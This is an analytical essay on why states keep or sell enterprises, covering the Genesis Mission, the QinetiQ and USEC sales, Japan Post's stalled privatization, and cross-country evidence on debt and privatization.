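The laboratories' newest mission is artificial intelligence. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which involves all seventeen laboratories and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and experimental equipment in one platform, where AI systems would help form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. The department's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). This research role is separate from the work of the state bodies that now oversee AI developers.

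Sunk capability helps explain why the department got the job. AI companies have more money and can buy their own computers, but they cannot easily reproduce decades of experimental data or a particle accelerator. The laboratories also had the staff to start quickly, and the order required a first demonstration of the platform by mid-2026 (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

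Genesis is also giving many organisations far from any national laboratory something to lose if the programme ends. In July 2026 the department selected nearly 300 projects from applications spanning all 50 states (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). A related computing platform gave 342 organisations, including universities and companies, access in its first funding round (GovCIO Media, *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*).

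*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing to the mission. Its head, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, some researchers who depend on the department are losing funds to the mission and have a reason to oppose it.

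## Secrecy and the sale of defence and nuclear enterprises

Secrecy gave the weapons laboratories some protection, because few outsiders could judge their work. It can also make a state enterprise hard to sell, but the United States sold its uranium enrichment business in 1998, and Britain sold most of its defence research agency in stages from 2003. In both cases, managers who knew the business far better than ministers or bidders helped shape the sale and profited from it.

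### How secrecy keeps control in place

Legislators can usually see what a secret laboratory costs, but not what it produces. They also cannot compare a warhead factory's prices with a competitor's, as they can with a state airline's fares. Waste can therefore continue for years without embarrassing a minister enough to act.

Secrecy also lowers the price a government can get. Buyers normally inspect a firm's contracts, equipment and accounts before they bid. At a secret site only people with security clearance can do so, and the government often rules out foreign companies. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be worth £60 million or £140 million to a buyer. Without a full inspection, the buyer might offer £80 million, which is the average of £100 million less a margin for risk. A government that values keeping the laboratory at £90 million would refuse, although the buyer might have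 paid more after a full inspection.

The staff and buildings of defence and nuclear enterprises are hard to put to other uses. Scientists with security clearances cannot show civilian customers their best work, and few companies want to rent offices inside a guarded site. The government therefore remains the main customer after a sale. Prospective owners know that it could cut its orders or push down prices, so they ask for a long contract before they buy. That contract gives the state lasting influence over what the firm does.

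Private companies build most American and British weapons despite these obstacles, so state ownership is not necessary. Rules restrict who may work on the weapons and who may own the companies. Secrecy matters more when the state already owns an enterprise and has to find a buyer for it.

If a sale goes ahead, secrecy tends to help insiders, who in these two cases were the senior managers. They write the business plan and know which projects are likely to pay. Officials rely on them to explain the business, while outside bidders offer less because they cannot see all of it. Managers who buy shares at that low price gain if the firm turns out to be worth more, even if they have misled nobody.

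### Dividing Britain's defence research agency

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) tested weapons for the British Ministry of Defence and advised it on which to buy. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40 per cent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, according to *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office. In 1997 DERA's managers recommended either franchising its work to laboratories under academic management or bringing in private investors. They estimated that selling the whole agency would raise £780 million. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report* (2008), MPs complained that the managers had not drawn attention to what they might gain personally, and that the ministry had accepted their advice without an independent check.

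Secrecy limited what the ministry could sell. The ministry first favoured privatizing almost all of DERA, but dropped that plan in May 1999, mainly because American defence officials objected to private ownership of units that worked with foreign laboratories. In July 2001 it divided the agency instead. The most sensitive work, with about a quarter of the staff, went to the state-owned Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The rest became QinetiQ, a company the ministry initially owned outright. The sensitive part has stayed with the state ever since, which is the clearest sign in this case that secrecy prolongs state control.

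Defence companies also had secrets at stake. They had shared designs freely with DERA when it was part of the ministry, and its successor, QinetiQ, was about to become their competitor. Officials sorted about 148,000 records, mostly within eight months, to decide which ones QinetiQ could keep. The companies doubted that such a hurried exercise had protected them, although none had sued by 2007.

### What QinetiQ fetched and who gained

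The ministry wanted a partner to build up QinetiQ before floating it on the stock market. It barred arms manufacturers from buying a stake, because QinetiQ would advise the ministry on their products. In May 2002 seven bidders valued the business at between £450 million and £600 million, including its debt. After examining it more closely, only two made acceptable final bids. Carlyle, an American private equity firm, won with an offer that valued QinetiQ at £374 million, then negotiated this down to £319 million once it had no competitor left.

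When the sale closed in February 2003, Carlyle paid £42 million for about a third of the shares. The ministry received £155 million in all, most of it from loan repayments and the sale of a surplus property. Carlyle's stake was cheap because the new company carried a lot of debt, which left its shares worth only £125 million. The debt also meant that any growth in the business would raise the value of the shares sharply.

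The managers' shares were even more sensitive to changes in the company's value. Carlyle and the ministry held £9 in preference shares, which paid a fixed 9 per cent, for every £1 in ordinary shares. The ten most senior managers bought only ordinary shares. They would receive extra shares if the other investors' holdings more than tripled in value, and more again if those holdings more than quadrupled. The flotation in February 2006 valued all the shares at £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money.

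| Shareholder | Invested | Value at flotation | Value per £1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten managers | £0.54m | £107m | £200 |
| Wider group of 245 managers | £0.45m | £65m | £145 |
| Staff investment scheme | £4.6m | £41m | £9 |
| Carlyle | £42m | £374m | £9 |
| Ministry of Defence | £78m | £690m | £9 |

The auditors' figures imply that roughly £60 million of the top ten managers' £107 million came from the extra shares. Without those shares, the ten would still have received about 85 times what they invested. The chief executive, Sir John Chisholm, turned about £130,000 into £26 million.

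Chisholm told the auditors he had warned the ministry that a private equity deal might bring managers large returns. But he thought Carlyle's first offer was too low. It set aside 10 per cent of the shares for managers and staff, and Carlyle then raised the maximum to 20 per cent. Chisholm told MPs he had wanted the increase so that more employees could take part, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2007). Every employee could buy shares, though most chose not to.

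Hidden knowledge explains only a little of this gain. QinetiQ's value rose mostly because it bought several American defence companies and defence and technology shares recovered. The auditors' consultants found that Carlyle had put no value on future income from QinetiQ's inventions, which managers could judge better. But the division that sold those inventions was still losing money in 2007, so Carlyle may have been right.

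### The auditors' case and the ministry's reply

The auditors criticised the ministry most for choosing Carlyle before it had settled the terms of a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion in revenue, to run the ministry's test ranges. Other bidders had been unable to value the contract properly, and Carlyle used the uncertainty to take £30 million off the price. The auditors' consultants thought QinetiQ was worth between £341 million and £513 million at the time.

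The National Audit Office also found that the ministry had taken no specialist advice on the managers' shares. Officials had tested the scheme only for growth of up to five times, which would have made Chisholm £10 million at most, but the shares rose about tenfold in value. The ministry also had little reason to hold out for a better price, because government spending plans had already credited it with £250 million from the sale and the Treasury would take anything above that.

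The ministry replied that a delay would have damaged morale and relations with customers, and that Carlyle might have withdrawn. It dismissed the consultants' valuation as theoretical. It also pointed to its total return of more than £800 million, made up of £576 million in cash by October 2007 and a remaining 19 per cent stake, which it sold in September 2008. MPs had accused the managers of profiteering. According to Shifrin (2008), in *Government responds to Qinetiq furore*, the government answered that the managers' returns had to be seen in the context of that total.

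The Public Accounts Committee claimed that taxpayers could have received about £90 million more, which the Ministry of Defence (2008) called "pure speculation". The committee's calculation halves the shares available to managers and staff but leaves QinetiQ's value at flotation unchanged, so the figure is right only if the managers would have built up the company just as well for half the reward. That seems likely, since the top ten managers would still have received about 180 times what they invested.

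The ministry kept a good deal of control after the sale:

- A special share, which lets it veto deals that would give outsiders unacceptable influence and, since the flotation, make some large shareholders sell.
- A right to make QinetiQ separate staff who advise on a purchase from staff who bid for the work.
- The contract for the test ranges, which it extended in 2025 from 2028 to 2033.

The British government also remained QinetiQ's main customer, providing 57 per cent of its revenue in 2006, mostly through contracts awarded without competition. The government depended on QinetiQ too, and the auditors warned that the company might be able to raise its prices if no other company could run the ranges.

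### USEC and the Russian warheads

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the form of uranium that splits most easily. The US government built enrichment plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, in the 1950s to supply its bomb programme, and from the 1960s they mainly made fuel for power stations. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 transferred the business to a new government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which leased the plants. The Treasury floated USEC on the stock market in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion, including $500 million that USEC had borrowed.

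USEC also had a diplomatic task as the only company the government authorised to buy Russian reactor fuel under a 1993 agreement. The United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads over twenty years, after Russia had diluted it into fuel. The material was enough for more than 20,000 weapons, and the deal was worth an estimated $12 billion to Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*.

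This duty conflicted with profit. Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort that enrichment takes. In 2000 USEC paid Russia about $88 a unit, but for most of the year it could make an extra unit at its own plants for about $60. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, gave these figures in testimony published in the House Commerce Committee's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). USEC bought 5.5 million units a year, so the difference could have reached $154 million, although USEC estimated it at about $100 million. The imports also left USEC's plants partly idle, so it had to spread their fixed costs over fewer units.

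Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers until 1997, had opposed the sale because, he argued, a company answerable to shareholders would try to slow the imports, while the country's interest was to bring in as much of the uranium as possible. He doubted that regulators could prevent this. He also told the committee that USEC, while still state-owned, had declined a Russian offer of more uranium and paid to keep the matter secret.

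The conflict surfaced soon after the flotation. The government had given USEC a large stock of natural uranium, and the prospect of USEC selling it pushed down the market price, making the deal worth less to Russia. Russia suspended deliveries, and Congress provided $325 million to restore them. In late 1999 USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, complained that the company should not have to "subsidize national security" (The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*). USEC asked for $200 million in aid and threatened to stop acting as the government's buyer.

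The government refused, and USEC backed down that December. Government Executive (2001) reported that nearly half the enriched uranium USEC sold each year came from Russia, so leaving the role would have harmed its business. Ernest Moniz, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, took USEC's decision to stay as a sign that the role was worth having. But the role was valuable partly because it let USEC control the flow of a competing product.

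In 2001 the physicist Thomas Neff, who had first proposed the Russian purchase, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that USEC's actions had often conflicted with the purchase's public aims. USEC replied that its commercial interests and national security were aligned (Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*). Pricing terms closer to the market later eased the conflict, and the purchase of all 500 tonnes was completed on schedule in 2013 (Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History*, 2026). Stiglitz had correctly identified the incentive, but public money and the better contract terms kept it from stopping the purchase.

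### A sale behind closed doors

USEC's directors chose the flotation in closed meetings. The union went to court for the transcripts and received them in 1999, a year after the sale. Miller quotes them at length in his testimony, but his union wanted the business returned to public ownership and had reason to choose the most damaging passages.

USEC's plan relied on a laser method of enrichment called AVLIS. Rival bidders, including a group led by Carlyle and the arms maker Lockheed Martin, doubted that it would be profitable. One director worried that the board had only one source of information about it. The chairman said that bringing in an independent expert was not practical at that point, and invited Timbers to respond to the rivals' doubts. Timbers, who called himself "very biased" towards his own plan, assured the directors that AVLIS would succeed. They approved the flotation by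 three votes to one, and USEC abandoned AVLIS less than a year later. By then Timbers's salary had risen from $325,000 to $600,000, before a bonus and shares.

The Treasury argued in its defence that a flotation carried less financing risk than Carlyle's offer, and that it had made USEC accept limits on pay, layoffs and plant closures. USEC had to run both plants until 2005 unless certain events occurred, such as the loss of its investment-grade credit rating. In February 2000 it announced a plan to buy back more of its shares, and a rating agency downgraded it the next day. Miller accused USEC of engineering the downgrade. Falling profits had already put the rating at risk, but a safeguard is weak if a company can escape it through its own borrowing. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001.

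### From USEC to Centrus

USEC closed its last enrichment plant, at Paducah, in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Its plants used an old process that consumed enormous amounts of electricity, and the company had struggled to finance centrifuges to replace them. Demand for fuel had also fallen after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The company emerged from bankruptcy that September as Centrus Energy.

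The US government still needed domestic enrichment after it sold its enrichment capability, partly because international agreements prevent it from using foreign enrichment technology for its weapons programme. In 2019 the Department of Energy hired Centrus to build a small set of centrifuges in Ohio, which began producing fuel for advanced reactors in 2023. In June 2025 the department extended that contract for a year, for about $110 million. In January 2026 it announced awards of $2.7 billion over ten years to rebuild domestic enrichment, divided equally between three suppliers, a Centrus subsidiary, the start-up General Matter and the American arm of the French company Orano.

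### Secrecy, a single customer or a bad sale

Most of what went wrong at QinetiQ came from the design of the sale. Choosing a buyer before settling the main contract would have weakened the ministry's bargaining position in any industry. The ministry could also have capped the managers' gains without revealing any secrets. Secrecy and the related fear of conflicts of interest did reduce the number of possible buyers, but a poor stock market also discouraged bids.

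Secrecy did more harm at USEC, although little of it protected nuclear technology. An open debate might have exposed the doubts about AVLIS before investors bought the shares, and Stiglitz believed it might have stopped the sale. But it would not have made the old plants cheaper to run, so the bankruptcy probably had more to do with technology and the market than with secrecy. The conflict over Russian uranium was a design failure, because the government gave a private company a public duty without paying for it.

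QinetiQ's dependence on the state helped it survive. The Ministry of Defence could not easily take its testing elsewhere, so it kept paying the company, which remained under close supervision. USEC, by contrast, sold mainly to power companies, which could turn to European suppliers. It came to rely on government contracts for new enrichment work only after its bankruptcy.

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's nuclear warheads, is a rough check on this reading. From 1993 private contractors ran it under the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model used at the American laboratories. The ministry ended the arrangement in July 2021, four years early, and made AWE a company it owns outright, saying it wanted a simpler relationship. AWE's work is more secret than QinetiQ's, and its managers could not profit from a flotation, so neither a low sale price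 nor insiders' shares can explain the change.

Secrecy does not explain well why the ministry took back control of AWE either, because ministry officials had clearance and could see how AWE was performing. By 2020 the expected cost of a new warhead assembly building had more than doubled. Private management offered the ministry little, because AWE had no other customers whose orders might have rewarded good management, and the ministry had to cover most of the overruns whoever was in charge. Taking back control was also easy, since the ministry only had to end a contract, whereas renationalizing QinetiQ would have meant buying out its shareholders.

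## Public expectations and the partial privatization of Japan Post

Most households use a post office and notice when one closes, while few deal with a warhead factory. After decades of state provision, people may see such a service as something the state owes them, as many American homebuyers see cheap mortgages. They then judge a sale mainly by what they could lose.

People usually weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose privatization would save a villager ¥3,000 a year in charges but close a local counter worth ¥2,000 a year to her (both figures are invented). She would be ¥1,000 a year better off, but if she counts losses double, she treats losing the counter as a ¥4,000 loss and opposes the sale. If she had never had a counter and could choose between getting one and paying ¥3,000 less, she would choose the lower charges.

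### How experience shapes beliefs about the state

Germany's division let economists test whether living with a large state changes what people want from it, because few Germans had chosen which side of the border they lived on in 1945. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans after reunification, using a household survey that asked how far the state should provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention, even after the economists accounted for what each person stood to gain. The gap was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

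NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* gives two possible reasons why East Germans favour the state more than West Germans do. Schools may have taught them to, or they may have got used to a large public sector. Only the second reason is likely to apply to a state firm in a democracy. Emigration may also explain part of the difference, since about three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many of them presumably disliked the system.

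Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln calculated that the two populations' views would take one to two generations to converge fully. Any such estimate depends on the pace of convergence. If a gap of 10 points shrinks by 2 points every five years, it closes in 25 years. If it instead shrinks by a fifth of what remains every five years, about a third of it is left after 25 years. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that convergence had slowed significantly, and that East Germans still wanted more redistribution 27 years after reunification. Evidence from people born after reunification suggested that parents had passed on their views, so the original estimate may well have been too short.

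Argentina's government privatized most utilities in the 1990s but took back the main water company in 2006. For *Reality versus Propaganda in the Formation of Beliefs about Privatization* (2008), Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky surveyed people on low and middle incomes immediately after the takeover. Some lived in households that had gained running water under the private company. The economists compared each person's opinion of the water privatization with their opinion of other privatizations, which helps to separate experience of the water company from a general dislike of private ownership.

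Most respondents had a negative view. In the published version of the study, Di Tella and colleagues report that gaining water improved people's opinion by only 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The interviewers also read some respondents the president's criticisms of the private company, which almost cancelled that improvement. In the 2008 version, the criticisms made opinions 16 per cent more negative, but the effect was concentrated among households that had gained no water and so had not seen the company's investment for themselves.

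Both studies support the idea that experience shapes beliefs, but neither measures whether those beliefs keep a firm under state control. Japan's post office is a better case for studying that question, because politicians first ordered a full sale of its financial businesses and then withdrew the order.

### Postal savings and the postmasters

Japan's post office has taken savings deposits since 1875 and sold life insurance since 1916. Until 2001 it had to place its savings with the finance ministry, which lent the money to public bodies that built roads, housing and airports. After that, it invested mainly in government bonds. By 2005 the savings and insurance businesses together held more than ¥300 trillion, around a quarter of Japanese households' financial assets. Supporters of privatization argued that the system gave politicians cheap money for wasteful projects, and that private managers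 would lend it more productively.

Postmasters were the strongest opponents of the sale. About 19,000 of Japan's roughly 24,000 post offices had "special" postmasters, civil servants who often inherited the position from their fathers and rented the building to the state. Their national association gathered votes for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed for most of the time since 1955. They risked losing their civil servant status if Japan Post was sold, and their jobs if post offices closed.

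### The sale that Koizumi won

Junichiro Koizumi, the LDP prime minister from 2001 to 2006, had campaigned for postal privatization for years. In July 2005 his bills passed the lower house by only five votes, and on 8 August the upper house rejected them because many LDP members voted against or stayed away. Koizumi called a general election the same day. He refused to endorse the LDP members who had opposed him in the lower house and ran new candidates against them. The LDP won 296 of the 480 seats.

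Japan Post Group's own history, *民営・分社化（主要5社時代）*, shows how much the election changed parliament's mood. Lower-house committees had met 22 times and upper-house committees 14 times to consider the first bills, but they met only three times each on the nearly identical second set, which became law that October.

The LDP won only about 38 per cent of the party-list vote, so the result is weaker evidence of public enthusiasm than its seat count suggests. Koizumi had also promised to keep the service. His law required a nationwide network of post offices and set up a fund to support unprofitable services, with a target of ¥1 trillion. Voters could therefore support the sale without accepting that their own post office might close.

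On 1 October 2007 the government split the post office into a holding company and four subsidiaries, for mail, post office counters, savings and insurance. The government had to keep more than a third of the holding company but sell the rest as early as possible. The holding company had to sell all its shares in the savings and insurance subsidiaries by the end of September 2017.

### The freeze and the lost deadline

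Within weeks of the split, opposition parties introduced a bill to stop the share sales. They argued that a privately owned bank and insurer would not pay loss-making rural post offices to act as their agents, so many post offices would close. The upper house passed the bill, but the lower house, where the LDP had a majority, rejected it in December 2008.

In August 2009 the Democratic Party of Japan defeated the LDP and formed a coalition with two small parties. LDP opponents of privatization had founded one of them, the People's New Party, in 2005, and the postmasters supported it. The party had three seats in the lower house, but the Democrats needed its votes in the upper house. Its leader, Shizuka Kamei, became minister for postal reform.

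According to 日本郵政グループ, the cabinet in October described basic mail, savings and insurance services as a right of the people. In December parliament froze the share sales until another law set a date for resuming them, so state control would continue unless parliament acted. At six public meetings the company held that winter, customers said they feared rural post offices would close. That fear was probably genuine, but the meetings cannot show how widespread it was, because a government that opposed the sale wanted them held.

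The coalition failed to pass its permanent replacement for Koizumi's law, partly because it lost its upper-house majority in July 2010. The following year, Japan Post Group (日本郵政グループ) complained in *郵政改革について* that it could neither sell shares nor start new business while parliament delayed. Then the government needed money to rebuild after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. A law passed that November required it to sell its shares in the holding company as early as possible, but the freeze still prevented the sale.

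The Democrats, the LDP and a third party, Komeito, agreed on a compromise in March 2012 that became law in April. It ended the freeze and merged the mail and counter companies. The holding company was still supposed to sell all of the bank and the insurer, but without a deadline and only after considering the effect on universal service. The law also extended the universal service duty from mail to basic savings and insurance.

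| Law | Holding company's shares in the bank and insurer | Universal service duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Sell all by September 2017 | Mail |
| 2009 | Sell none until a further law | Mail |
| 2012 | Sell all, with no deadline | Mail, savings and insurance |
| 2026 | Keep more than a third of each | Mail, savings and insurance |

### Share sales and the law of 2026

The holding company, the bank and the insurer all listed on the stock market in November 2015, when investors bought about 11 per cent of each for a total of about ¥1.4 trillion. The government sold more of the holding company in 2017 and 2021, cutting its stake to about a third. The holding company reduced its stake in the insurer to just under half in 2021 and its stake in the bank to about half in March 2025.

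Sales since then have been small. In December 2025 the bank bought back 7,058,800 of its own shares for just under ¥15 billion, according to Japan IR's *Notice Concerning Results of Treasury Stock Acquisition* (2025). The holding company had agreed the day before to sell the same number, about 0.2 per cent of the bank.

Share buybacks can also increase the state's stake. Between August 2025 and March 2026 the holding company had permission to buy back up to 8.4 per cent of its own shares. If the government owned 34 per cent and sold no shares, a buyback of that size would lift its stake to about 37 per cent.

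On 19 June 2026 parliament abandoned the goal of full privatization for now. The new law requires the holding company to keep more than a third of both the bank and the insurer "for the foreseeable future", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Postal Privatization Revision Clears Diet* (2026). The holding company owns about half of each, so it may still sell roughly another sixth of each company's shares. The Democrats' failed 2010 bill contained the same minimum, according to the government's outline of it, 内閣官房's *郵政改革法案の概要*.

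The law also provides about ¥65 billion a year from fiscal 2027 to maintain the post office network, partly funded by dividends on the state's shares. Japan IR's *Approval of Business Plan for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a planned operating loss of ¥102.2 billion for the mail and counter company, and the subsidy would cover a little under two-thirds of a loss that size. Even the coalition that froze the sales had promised in 2010 not to put public money into the company. The government must also consider merging the holding company with the mail company within about two years, according to the rating agency JCR's *日本郵政に対する財政措置等の改正法が成立* (2026).

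The state has more control than its reduced stake of a third of the shares suggests. In 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications approved the holding company's annual business plan, its use of profits and its choice of directors. The ministry's *Approval of the Resolution Regarding the Appointment of Directors* (2026) records its approval of the directors.

The government's need for financing no longer explains this control well. Government bonds made up roughly three-quarters of the bank's assets soon after the split but less than a fifth by 2025. The fear that the bank would abandon rural counters is also a weaker explanation than it was, because since 2019 the law has required the bank and the insurer to help pay for the network. But that duty depends on their contracts with the post offices, and a large shareholder can more easily stop them from ending those contracts.

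### Did privatization harm the service?

Ichiro Ozawa, a veteran opposition politician, said after the 2026 law passed that privatization had only made mail more expensive and slower, and that taxpayers were now paying as well (J-CAST's *小沢一郎氏、改正郵政民営化法で自民党を猛批判* (2026)). The basic letter rate has risen from ¥80 at the split to ¥110, and Japan Post stopped delivering ordinary letters on Saturdays in October 2021.

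Supporters of privatization reply that the service that people feared losing still exists. When managers reorganized deliveries before the split, they moved delivery staff out of 1,048 of the 4,696 post offices that had them, but kept all the counters open. Japan still has about 24,000 post offices. Supporters can also point out that the number of letters has fallen by about half since 2001, which would have pushed up prices under any owner.

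The reply is convincing about letters, but the survival of the network is weak evidence of what private owners would do, because the law required the company to maintain it and the full sale that opponents feared never took place. Private status did not prevent abuses. In 2019 it emerged that post office staff had sold insurance improperly, in some cases leaving elderly customers paying for two policies at once. Commission from those policies helped pay for the counters, so the pressure to sell came partly from the need to fund the network.

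### Customers and postmasters

The postmasters lost in 2005, when Koizumi made the post office the main issue of a general election. They later did better in negotiations between parties. The 2009 election is poor evidence that the public had changed its mind, because many voters were angry with the LDP over the economy and pensions, and only one very small party made postal reform its central issue. That party's votes in the upper house explain the timing of the freeze better than any shift in public expectations does.

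The LDP's decision to give up the deadline in 2012 is harder to interpret. By the 2013 upper-house election the postmasters' association was supporting the party again, and the association's candidate won more than 400,000 votes. In 2019 he won about 600,000, the most of any LDP candidate on the national list. This was only about 1.2 per cent of the vote, but few other groups could deliver so many votes to one person. The LDP therefore had a good electoral reason to compromise, but its rural members would also have worried about post office closures.

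Comparing what Japan Post cut with what it kept helps separate the influence of customers from that of postmasters. Customers care about prices, delivery and counters, while the postmasters' jobs depend mainly on the counters. Letters became more expensive and slower to arrive, but almost all the post offices stayed open, which suggests that the postmasters influenced which parts of the service survived. The comparison is imperfect because falling mail volumes gave the company a reason to cut deliveries, and elderly villagers still needed somewhere to withdraw their pensions.

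Lobbying also probably does not fully explain the 2026 law. The association's candidate in 2022 won about 414,000 votes, nearly a third fewer than in 2019, yet parliament then gave the network a subsidy it had never had. Since 2005, politicians of all parties have promised to keep the network, including Koizumi, who did not want to please the postmasters. Public expectations seem to have ruled out openly closing large numbers of post offices, while the postmasters had more influence on when the share sales stopped.

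The government is now reconsidering how often and how fast Japan Post must deliver. At a hearing in November 2026, an association of bulk mailers proposed removing many postboxes to reduce costs, while a national housewives' federation wanted public money to maintain the service (日本時事新聞's *郵便ポストの大幅削減、メーリング業界団体が提言* (2026)). The federation has no post offices to protect, so its request is better evidence of wider public expectations than the postmasters' campaigns, though it may not represent younger people who rarely send letters.

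## Fiscal strain and foreign competition as causes of privatization

A need for money can push a government towards a sale it has been putting off. After the 2011 earthquake, Japan's parliament told the government to sell shares in Japan Post's holding company to help pay for rebuilding. Foreign competition can also push a government to sell by making a state firm more expensive to keep. But both pressures sometimes favor state ownership. A government short of money may keep a firm that earns a lot, and a government that fears foreign rivals may buy shares in domestic firms.

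### How the two pressures work

A government is under fiscal strain when it struggles to finance its debts or deficits. Selling a firm brings in cash once, and selling a loss-making firm also ends its subsidies. The same firm rarely offers both benefits, because buyers pay most for profitable firms, which need no subsidy. In *Privatisation Around the World*, Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco (2001) expected a government in financial trouble to sell its more profitable companies first.

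Foreign competition can increase a state firm's losses and make them harder for the government to cover. A state airline with a protected home market can charge high fares to cover high costs. If the government lets in foreign airlines, passengers leave and the airline's losses grow. When capital can move freely between countries, investors can avoid a country that taxes them heavily to support such a firm. Foreign competition also often comes with new legal limits on state aid.

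Trade rules may stop a government from covering a state firm's losses. European Union (EU) law generally bars aid that distorts competition between members unless the European Commission approves it. New capital for a state firm counts as aid if no private investor would have provided it on the same terms. These rules weaken the expectation that the state will cover a firm's losses, which economists call the soft budget constraint. EU law does not forbid state ownership, so a government can keep a firm that covers its own costs.

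### A smaller deficit without a richer state

Suppose a state firm earns €10 million every year, forever, and pays it all to the treasury (all figures are invented). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those profits are worth €10 million ÷ 0.05, or €200 million. The government also borrows at 5 per cent, and its budget counts money from asset sales as revenue. The government sells the firm on the last day of the year, after collecting that year's profit.

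| | No sale | Sale at €200m | Sale at €160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's deficit | €300m | €100m | €140m |
| Change in the state's net worth | None | None | €40m lower |
| Profit lost each later year | None | €10m | €10m |
| Interest saved each later year | None | €10m | €8m |

At the full price, the government gives up an asset worth €200 million and reduces its debt by €200 million, so its net worth doesn't change. At the lower price, this year's deficit still falls by more than half, but the government loses €40 million in net worth and its deficit is €2 million higher in every later year. A minister who has to meet a deficit target this year may accept the lower price.

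A sale can make the state richer even if the buyer would run the firm no better. Giving away a firm that loses €10 million a year would raise the state's net worth by €200 million, if the losses would otherwise have continued and the government could really refuse to cover them afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that governments short of money sell even when they gain nothing overall, because they prefer certain cash now to uncertain dividends later.

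EU accounting rules limit this temptation. Money from selling shares reduces a member's debt, but it does not count towards the deficit.

### Debt and sales in 34 countries

Bortolotti and colleagues studied privatization in 34 countries between 1977 and 1999, excluding former communist economies. Their data contain 589 observations, each covering one country in one year, and governments made at least one sale in 251 of them. Public debt averaged 57 per cent of national output in the years with a sale and 45 per cent in the years without one.

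They then estimated how the previous year's debt affected the chance of a sale, allowing for income, growth, the stock market and the government's politics. They found a small effect. For a country with an average chance of selling, their estimates imply that an extra 10 points of debt would raise that chance from about 43 to 45 per cent. But among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the same increase would raise it from about 50 to almost 80 per cent.

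The OECD figure is suspiciously large. Debt rose in many rich countries during these two decades while privatization spread between countries, so the two would have moved together even if neither caused the other. The equations control for lasting differences between countries but do not include year effects, which would have removed the shared trend.

Debt also had little effect on how much governments sold. In years with a sale, governments with high prior debt did not raise more money as a share of national output. Some estimates suggest that indebted governments sold slightly smaller stakes. Partial sales were common everywhere. Among the 617 companies in the study's public share offerings, governments sold a majority of the shares in only 30 per cent. A government that mainly wants cash can sell a minority stake and keep control, so fiscal strain explains sales better than it explains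 the end of state control.

A government that wants to sell state firms also needs buyers. The stock market was worth about 50 per cent of national output in years with a sale and 27 per cent in other years, a difference that remained after the economists adjusted for income and debt. Countries with a German legal tradition privatized less often. The economists suggest that powerful banks there profited from lending to state firms and resisted privatization, though they did not test this directly.

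Italy shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of debt on privatization. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited debt and deficits for countries that wanted to join the single European currency. Italy's debt was then about 105 per cent of national output. Over the next eight years the Italian treasury raised about $101 billion from sales and used it to repay debt, while the deficit fell from 10 per cent of output to 1.9 per cent. But in the same years the old governing parties collapsed and share prices boomed, and both would have made selling easier. Most of the fall in the deficit must have had other causes, since the sales could reduce it only by saving interest.

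### What a panel regression can show

Studies like this one use panel data, which follow many countries over many years. A regression estimates how closely two things move together when other measured factors stay the same. Country fixed effects make the regression compare Italy in high-debt years with Italy in low-debt years, so permanent features such as its legal system cannot produce the result. Year fixed effects remove the influence of events that affected every country at once, such as a worldwide fall in share prices.

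Neither allowance accounts for a change specific to one country at one time. A debt crisis might bring to power a reforming party that would have sold state firms even with a balanced budget. The estimated effect of debt would then include sales that came from the party's beliefs. Researchers can control for whether the government is on the right, as Bortolotti and colleagues did, but two conservative governments may differ greatly in how much they want to sell.

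Privatization can also affect debt, because governments use sale proceeds to repay it. Using the previous year's debt reduces this problem, since this year's sale cannot change it. But a programme of sales often lasts several years, so earlier sales may already have lowered last year's debt. This would make the estimated effect of fiscal strain too small, while a crisis that also brings in reformers would make it too large. The data do not show which error is larger.

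### Deficits and IMF loans in 96 countries

Brune, Garrett and Kogut (2004), in *The International Monetary Fund and the Global Spread of Privatization*, used a larger sample of 96 countries from 1985 to 1999. They first compared each country's total privatization proceeds over the fifteen years with its finances in the early 1980s. Each additional percentage point of national output in a country's deficit was associated with extra sales worth about 0.3 per cent of output, a modest amount given that average proceeds were close to 10 per cent.

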